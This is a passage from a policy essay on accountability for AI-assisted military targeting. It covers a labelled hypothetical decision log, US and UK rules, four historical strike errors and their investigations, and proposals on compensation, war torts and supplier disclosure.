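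### A log of one decision

A log of what the software displayed and what people overruled would make many of the other safeguards easier to check, though it would not directly prevent a mistake. The table shows an invented log for a strike on the clinic, combining features of several variants. The officer opened the file at 02:00.

| Field | Entry | Question about blame |
|---|---|---|
| Software approval | Version 8.2, accepted by Colonel Hale | Who accepted the software? |
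| Test results | None for storage buildings | Should someone have measured the error rate? |
| Sources not searched | Army medical service, no reason given | Who left out the medical records? |
| First judgement | 02:01, before the software's answer: "Fairly sure it's a store, but newest image is five weeks old" | Did the officer have doubts? |
| Saved screens | 95 per cent confidence, no warnings | Did the display mislead him? |
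| Reports listed and opened | 45 listed, 30 opened; number 40, a patrol's report on the clinic, unopened | Did he have the decisive report in front of him? |
| Time limit | Ten minutes, by standing order of headquarters; no sign that the enemy was moving the ammunition | Could the strike have waited, and who set the pace? |
| Requests for checks | 02:04, officer asks for a drone; 02:06, operations desk refuses | Did he try to find out more, and who stopped him? |
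| Disagreements | 02:08, legal adviser asks for a newer image; officer overrules her | Who objected, and who overruled the objection? |
| Decision and reason | 02:10, approved: "High confidence, lorries seen" | What did he rely on? |
| Later corrections | 09:30, medical service reports the clinic; software unchanged a week later | Did the army act on what it had learned? |

If investigators had only the approval, they might blame the officer alone. Based on the full log, he seems to deserve part of the blame, because he knew the image was old and overruled an adviser who shared his doubt. But headquarters had imposed a ten-minute limit without an evident military need, and Hale had accepted software that nobody had tested on such buildings. If the log had shown that the officer opened report 40, he would be much more to blame.

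The software could fill in most of these fields automatically, so the log need not take the officer long. It would show which reports the officer opened, but not whether he read them. Officers who expect an investigation may write reasons to protect themselves, or paste the same sentence into every entry. Someone outside the unit should therefore hold a copy that the unit cannot alter, and should read a sample even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. For a force making 1,000 decisions a day, a 2 per cent sample would be 20 logs. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, also argues that the records should support independent review, not just internal record-keeping.

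S. 4682, a pending U.S. Senate bill, would require records of relevant target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, in enough detail for a review after an attack. The HALO Act has similar wording and would also require the records to name the accountable commander. These requirements would cover the officer's approval and probably the 95 per cent figure, but it is less clear whether they would cover the database that the software never searched or the reports that the officer never opened.

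### Which safeguards are binding

Most of the existing rules are either internal policies or voluntary commitments.

| Rule | Legal force in late 2026 | Does it cover decision-support software? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Binds the parties to the Protocol | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it | No |
| US responsible-AI memo (2021) | Guidance | Yes |
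| US defence act for 2026 | Law | Partly, through a framework for assessing AI models |
| US defence bills for 2027 | Not yet law | The House committee's version would |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Binds the Ministry of Defence as internal policy | Yes |
| UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 | Not binding | Yes, in general terms |
| 2026 summit declaration | Voluntary | Yes, in general terms |

The GAO survey shows the weakness of guidance. Four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is "not a department instruction". The 2026 defence act goes further by requiring the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A general assessment of a model may still give little information about how well it recognises clinics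 in a particular country.

Congress could change more through the 2027 defence bill, which it had not completed by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 in June, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9, MeriTalk reported. The House version would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning and include guidelines for AI systems that support or recommend decisions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change".

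The Senate version would write the existing review process into law, require records of how systems select targets, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. It incorporates much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, Kelly aimed to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. In its text, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

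Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the senators' efforts but find important gaps in the protection of civilians. Another critic, quoted in Small Wars Journal, wants more specific rules to make human oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". Witnesses in Congress also said in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

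Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936 in November 2024. It is broader than the American directive because it covers AI throughout the ministry's work, including software that only informs decisions. It requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, which is close to the proposal for a named official. But it is policy rather than legislation, and the ministry supervises its own compliance.

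UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life, from design to use. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A further resolution in 2025 led to informal exchanges among states in June 2026. Neither resolution requires states to test their software or keep logs. Before the exchanges, Human Rights Watch warned that protection for civilians could gradually weaken if states accepted a machine's probabilities in place of a legal assessment.

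Governments have also met outside the UN at a series of summits on responsible military AI. The declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, affirmed human responsibility and called for risk assessments, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and the United States and China were not among them.

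## Investigation, discipline and compensation after harm

When an attack kills the wrong people, the armed force that carried it out usually investigates itself. In four American cases, as in the clinic example, someone acted on bad or misread information and killed people who were not lawful targets. AI played no known part in any of the four, so they give an idea of how accountability works even without software that ranks and recommends.

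### Four American errors

| | Iran Air Flight 655 (1988) | Chinese embassy, Belgrade (1999) | Hospital, Kunduz (2015) | Car, Kabul (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 290 | 3 | At least 30 by the official count, 42 according to MSF | 10, including 7 children |
| Cause found | Crew misread radar data under stress | Faulty method of locating the target, and outdated databases | Aircrew mistook the hospital for a building 400 metres away | Misidentified car and poor communication |
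| Investigators | A rear admiral from Central Command | CIA inspector general, then a CIA board | Three generals from outside Afghanistan | The Air Force's inspector general |
| Discipline | None, after the Pentagon withdrew a letter to a lieutenant commander | One CIA employee fired; six warned or reprimanded, including a senior officer and four managers | 16 service members, including a general; no criminal charges | None |
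| Payment | Settlement with Iran in 1996 | $4.5 million for the victims and $28 million for the building | Condolence payments to more than 170 people and families; $5.7 million approved for rebuilding | Condolence payments offered; no sum announced |
| Published | Censored report | CIA director's testimony and the explanation given to China | Censored report | Summary of a classified report |

The captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire on an Iran Air airliner about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of it as a possible threat, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), found that the ship's Aegis system had shown the airliner climbing. A sailor reported that it was descending, and the officer coordinating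 air defence told the captain so without checking the screen in front of him.

The equipment made mistakes easier. Another sailor linked the airliner to a military identification signal, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport. His device kept picking up signals from the airport because its range changed only when he adjusted it by hand. The captain's large screens could not show live altitude. Fogarty still called Aegis's performance "excellent". *What is Human in Judgment?* credits the system with identifying the aircraft as civilian, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it could not identify types of aircraft.

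Fogarty recommended no discipline. His superior, General George Crist, thought the false report of a descent might have been decisive and sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that it had been decisive and advised withdrawing the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew it. The letter was meant to be private and "non-punitive", but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Carlucci said no such letter could be non-punitive after so much publicity.

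CIA staff wanted to bomb a Yugoslav military supply office in Belgrade. They had its street address but not its coordinates, so an officer estimated them with a land-navigation technique that was too imprecise for bombing. The coordinates he produced were those of the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the right building. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet told Congress that nobody had caught the mistake because American databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Reviewers also checked the coordinates only against a database entry for the same target, so they confirmed the error.

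Some CIA employees knew where the embassy was, but nobody asked them. One intelligence officer suspected that the supply office was a block away from the target, and he called the task force in Naples three days before the attack. When he called again on the night of the attack, the aircraft was already on its way.

The CIA announced its sanctions 11 months later. The six people it warned or reprimanded could not get a raise or promotion for a year, according to Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000). Officials called the person it fired a mid-level employee, but AFIO, an association of former intelligence officers, cites a New York Times report that the person was a contract worker. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) gives the total number sanctioned as eight, not seven. Tenet praised the officer who had raised the early doubts,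 according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*.

MSF had given American officials the correct coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, and the military had entered them in its no-strike database. But CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that the gunship's crew could not readily access the database in flight. The crew opened fire at 2.08 a.m. MSF began calling American officials at 2.19, and the ground commander stopped the attack at 2.38.

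The punishments included removal from command, reprimands and retraining. According to CENTCOM (2016), General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. He did not call this a war crime, and CENTCOM explained that the term is usually reserved for intentional acts. CBS News reported that MSF called the punishments "out of proportion" to the deaths and destruction.

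A US drone strike in Kabul hit a white Toyota Corolla that the military had linked to Islamic State, killing Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other people. Lieutenant General Sami Said found a series of errors, including a failure to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). He still thought that misidentifying the car was "not unreasonable" given the available intelligence, according to Overt Defense's *No Disciplinary Measures Recommended Over Mistaken Kabul Drone Strike* (2021).

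The NZ Herald reports that Said ruled out all negligence, while Human Rights Watch (2021) quotes the narrower phrase "criminal negligence". The difference matters because the military can reprimand people for carelessness that is not a crime. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reports that two senior generals recommended improvements to strike operations but no discipline, and that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved their recommendations.

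### Whom the punishments reached

People who had produced the false information were sanctioned only after Belgrade. After Kunduz, the military disciplined people who had carried out or commanded the operation. Nobody was punished in the other two cases, and the main resulting change to equipment was to the Aegis displays.

Even after the Belgrade embassy bombing, only CIA employees seem to have been disciplined. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's mapping agency were also responsible for keeping the databases up to date, but no account of the discipline mentions anyone from either. Tenet told Congress that database upkeep was often the first thing agencies cut when money was tight, and that people saw it as "unrewarding, and unappreciated". He promised faster updates, and government agencies were to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. That rule would not have covered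 a school, and in Minab, 27 years later, a correction again failed to reach the database that the military used for targeting.

A lawyer for one of the reprimanded CIA men called them scapegoats for a faulty system. Another employee later sued, saying the agency had "falsely blamed" mid- and lower-ranking staff, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. Both had an obvious interest in this view, and the CIA also sanctioned managers. But Tenet said the mistake was not the fault of one person or organisation.

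Very little of this depends on AI. In Kunduz, as in variant C of the clinic case, the decisive information was in a database that the attackers could not see. Nothing in the Belgrade target file indicated that the location was an estimate, which created false confidence, as in variant D. On the *Vincennes*, as in variant A, the officer did not look at the correct information on his screen. The remedy after Kunduz was also ordinary. The military loaded the no-strike list onto its aircraft before they took off.

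AI changes the scale of targeting. Patricia Setari, who helped investigate the Belgrade bombing, writes in *Whether data centers or targeted bombs, don’t let AI make our decisions* (Fort Worth Star-Telegram, 2026) that building a target list in 1999 took thousands of analysts days or weeks, with lawyers at every step. She blames the Minab strike on the dismantling of that oversight. More reviewers would probably have helped at Minab, but the reviewers in 1999 failed to prevent the Belgrade bombing because they all relied on the same faulty data.

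### Facts first, verdicts later

Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law of armed conflict is not suited to giving the legal clarity the public wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. There is good reason to agree, since whether the attack was lawful depends largely on what the attackers knew or could have found out, and photographs of the ruins cannot show that.

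Early official accounts can also be badly wrong. Crowe first said the Iranian airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Anyone who judged the captain on Crowe's account would have been too lenient.

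But an investigation does not need to take long. Fogarty submitted his report 25 days after the Iran Air shootdown, and Carlucci approved it after 47 days. Campbell approved the Kunduz investigation after 49 days, though the public waited almost seven months for it. Said presented his findings on Kabul after 66 days. The Minab inquiry was still unpublished after almost nine months. A military could state within days whether it had carried out a strike and what it had meant to hit, publish the main facts within two or three months, and leave the legal verdict until later. Victims' families would then at least know what had happened without having to wait for the verdict.

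### Independent investigators

An independent body outside the chain of command could investigate serious mistakes. If AI had shaped the decision, investigators would need the power to copy the system's logs before an update or routine deletion changed them. They would also need to rerun the same version of the software on the same data, since a log may record a ranking but not the reasons for it.

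The *Vincennes* inquiry is the best evidence for giving investigators this access. Three other crew members supported the sailor who said the airliner was descending. With only witnesses to rely on, Fogarty might well have concluded that it had dived towards the ship. Instead, technical experts used the ship's recordings to reconstruct the last minutes second by second. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew's mistake arose because people under stress can unconsciously distort what they see to fit what they expect, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". An officer who expects software to be right could make the same mistake in good faith, and only a record of his screen would reveal it.

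Independence is harder to secure than access. Campbell chose generals from outside Afghanistan to investigate the Kunduz attack, but they were investigating his own command, and he decided which of their conclusions to accept. In his memo in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), he approved some of the general findings in full but only the final sentence of two paragraphs. MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, according to JURIST's *US report* (2016). The commission needs the consent of the states involved, and the inquiry never took place.

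Outside investigators may ask different questions. Crowe wrote that the airliner's failure to answer the ship's warnings was "significantly negligent". The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made its own report, which found that the warnings had gone out on the wrong frequency, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The American report says the ship used both the military and civilian emergency frequencies. But Fogarty also thought the warnings were ambiguous, because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, and that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening.

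The military's main objection to outside investigation is secrecy. A log could reveal to an enemy how the software finds targets and how to fool it, and witnesses may say less to outsiders who could ruin their careers. Investigators with security clearances could see everything and publish a version without the sensitive details, as the Pentagon itself did in 1988 and 2016. To get candid answers, a government could separate the inquiry into causes from any disciplinary case, as it commonly does for air accidents. Some of what witnesses admit could then not be used to punish them, which victims may find hard to accept, but disciplinary investigators could still collect the logs independently.

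### Reporting to the public and to parliament

Investigators cannot tell from a single case whether a mistake was rare. They need a register of incidents, including near misses, from which a defence ministry could also publish regular totals. The repository of failures proposed in the Senate's 2027 defence bill would be a start, although the public may never see its contents.

The military would first have to decide which incidents count as "AI-related". If the test is whether AI caused the mistake, commanders can nearly always answer that a person made the final decision. A better test is whether software nominated, ranked or summarised anything in the target's file, which can be checked automatically from a log. With such a log, the US military could have said whether it had used AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

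Totals would also allow comparisons between targets nominated with and without software. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets nominated with software turn out to be wrong, and 10 of 200 nominated without it. The error rates are 2 and 5 per cent, which would suggest that the software is more accurate unless it had been given the easier targets. Armed forces may object that publishing such figures helps the enemy's propaganda and penalises units that report honestly. Publishing them after six months, and only as totals for a whole command, would reduce both problems. Inspectors could discourage under-reporting by comparing the register with a sample of logs and with claims from outside groups such as Airwars.

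Parliaments can demand explanations that a ministry would prefer not to give. Tenet testified in public 76 days after the Belgrade bombing, and his account of the neglected databases is still one of the frankest official descriptions of how such errors happen. Legislators can also restrict a ministry's funds. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation and two others on civilian harm in Yemen, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026).

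Party loyalty is the usual weakness of such oversight, since a majority may not want to embarrass its own government. It is not always decisive, because the president's party controlled the committee that approved the travel limit. Lack of expertise may be a bigger problem. A legislator who receives a 3,000-page file may not know to ask which databases the software never searched. Auditors such as those at the GAO could read the file first and tell the committee what is missing. Even then, legislators' attention fades, and the neglected databases that Congress heard about in 1999 were still a problem in 2026.

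### Paying without admitting fault

Governments can pay victims quickly if they do not have to agree on who was to blame. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000) explains that the United States called its $4.5 million for the Belgrade victims a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid accepting legal liability. It agreed to the payment within three months of the bombing, long before the CIA disciplined anyone. Many governments want to keep such payments voluntary because they fear that regular payment could become a legal duty. Critics see the same policies as public relations, and *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements* records a debate between the two sides.

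Voluntary payments depend on what the payer is willing to give and on who is asking. The Belgrade payment averaged $150,000 for each of the 30 people killed or injured, and China negotiated it as a major power that had suspended military and human-rights talks with Washington. The families in Kunduz and Kabul had no such government negotiating for them, and Barakat's claim over the van at Barisha failed.

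A payment can also be used to end questions about what happened. The property agreement with China rested on the assumption that China would make no further demand for an explanation, an apology or punishment, but China demanded punishment again four months later. The families of people killed by a faulty ranking may want to know why it happened as much as they want money. A law could keep voluntary payments fast while removing much of the discretion. It could set a scale, a deadline and an appeal to someone outside the command, and state that accepting money does not end an investigation.

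### War torts and other no-fault liability

Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who compared Minab with the earlier strikes, has proposed going further and making states pay for harm to civilians from both lawful and unlawful acts of war. She calls her system "war torts", after the legal term for a civil wrong that requires compensation. At present, a state owes nothing for a lawful attack that killed the wrong people. Under her proposal, victims would need to show that a state's forces had caused the harm, but not who knew what or whether the check was feasible. That would help them greatly when the answers are in a secret log, and it would cover the rare software error that occurs even though everyone took care.

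States have an obvious reason to refuse, because they would be agreeing to pay for lawful attacks. Liability might deter some from justified interventions, such as stopping a massacre. Others might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians, and an enemy could increase the amount owed by hiding among them. On the worry about fees, Crootof argues that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, just as a violent driver can face both a prosecution and a claim for damages. States might find it easier to accept no-fault liability only where their forces misidentified what they hit. This narrower rule would cover all four American cases but not people harmed because they lived near a real ammunition store. A national parliament could enact it without waiting for a treaty.

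Liability could also give states a financial reason to check targets. Suppose software nominates 5,000 buildings, 50 of them wrongly, and each mistaken strike kills two people. At $150,000 for each death, the state would owe $15 million. A check that costs $5 million and catches half of the errors would save 50 lives and $7.5 million in compensation. At the much smaller sums that governments often pay in poor countries, the same check would cost the state more than it saved.

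Compensation creates an incentive to prevent mistakes only if whoever can prevent them pays. That did not happen after the Belgrade bombing. The CIA had chosen the target, but the $4.5 million came from Pentagon funds, and the administration asked Congress to take the $28 million from the foreign aid budget. Dumbaugh notes that some might consider the CIA's own budget a better source. For mistakes involving software, a defence ministry could charge the command that set the pace or the office that approved the system, depending on what the investigation found.

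### What suppliers should have to disclose

When a government buys targeting software, the contract can require the supplier to hand over test results for each type of target, list the data the system does not check, describe what each update changes, and report newly discovered faults within a few days. It can also require the supplier to keep its own records and help investigators after a mistake. A penalty for hiding a fault, such as losing part of the fee, would give the supplier a reason to comply.

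Suppliers may reply that their test results are trade secrets, but this is manageable because the information would go to the buyer and to investigators, not to competitors. They may also reply that they don't know how an army uses their products. Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's part in the Minab strike suggests that this is a real difficulty, although Amnesty International USA accuses him of shifting the blame to the military. The contract should therefore also oblige the army to tell the supplier about errors in use, because otherwise the people best able to correct the software may never hear about them.

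Some armies may prefer not to receive bad news about software they have already bought. A contract could require the supplier to send a copy of each disclosure to an inspector or to parliament's auditors. In variant D, someone outside the procurement office would then have known that the software was right about only 70 per cent of such buildings, and could have asked why the officer's screen still showed 95 per cent.
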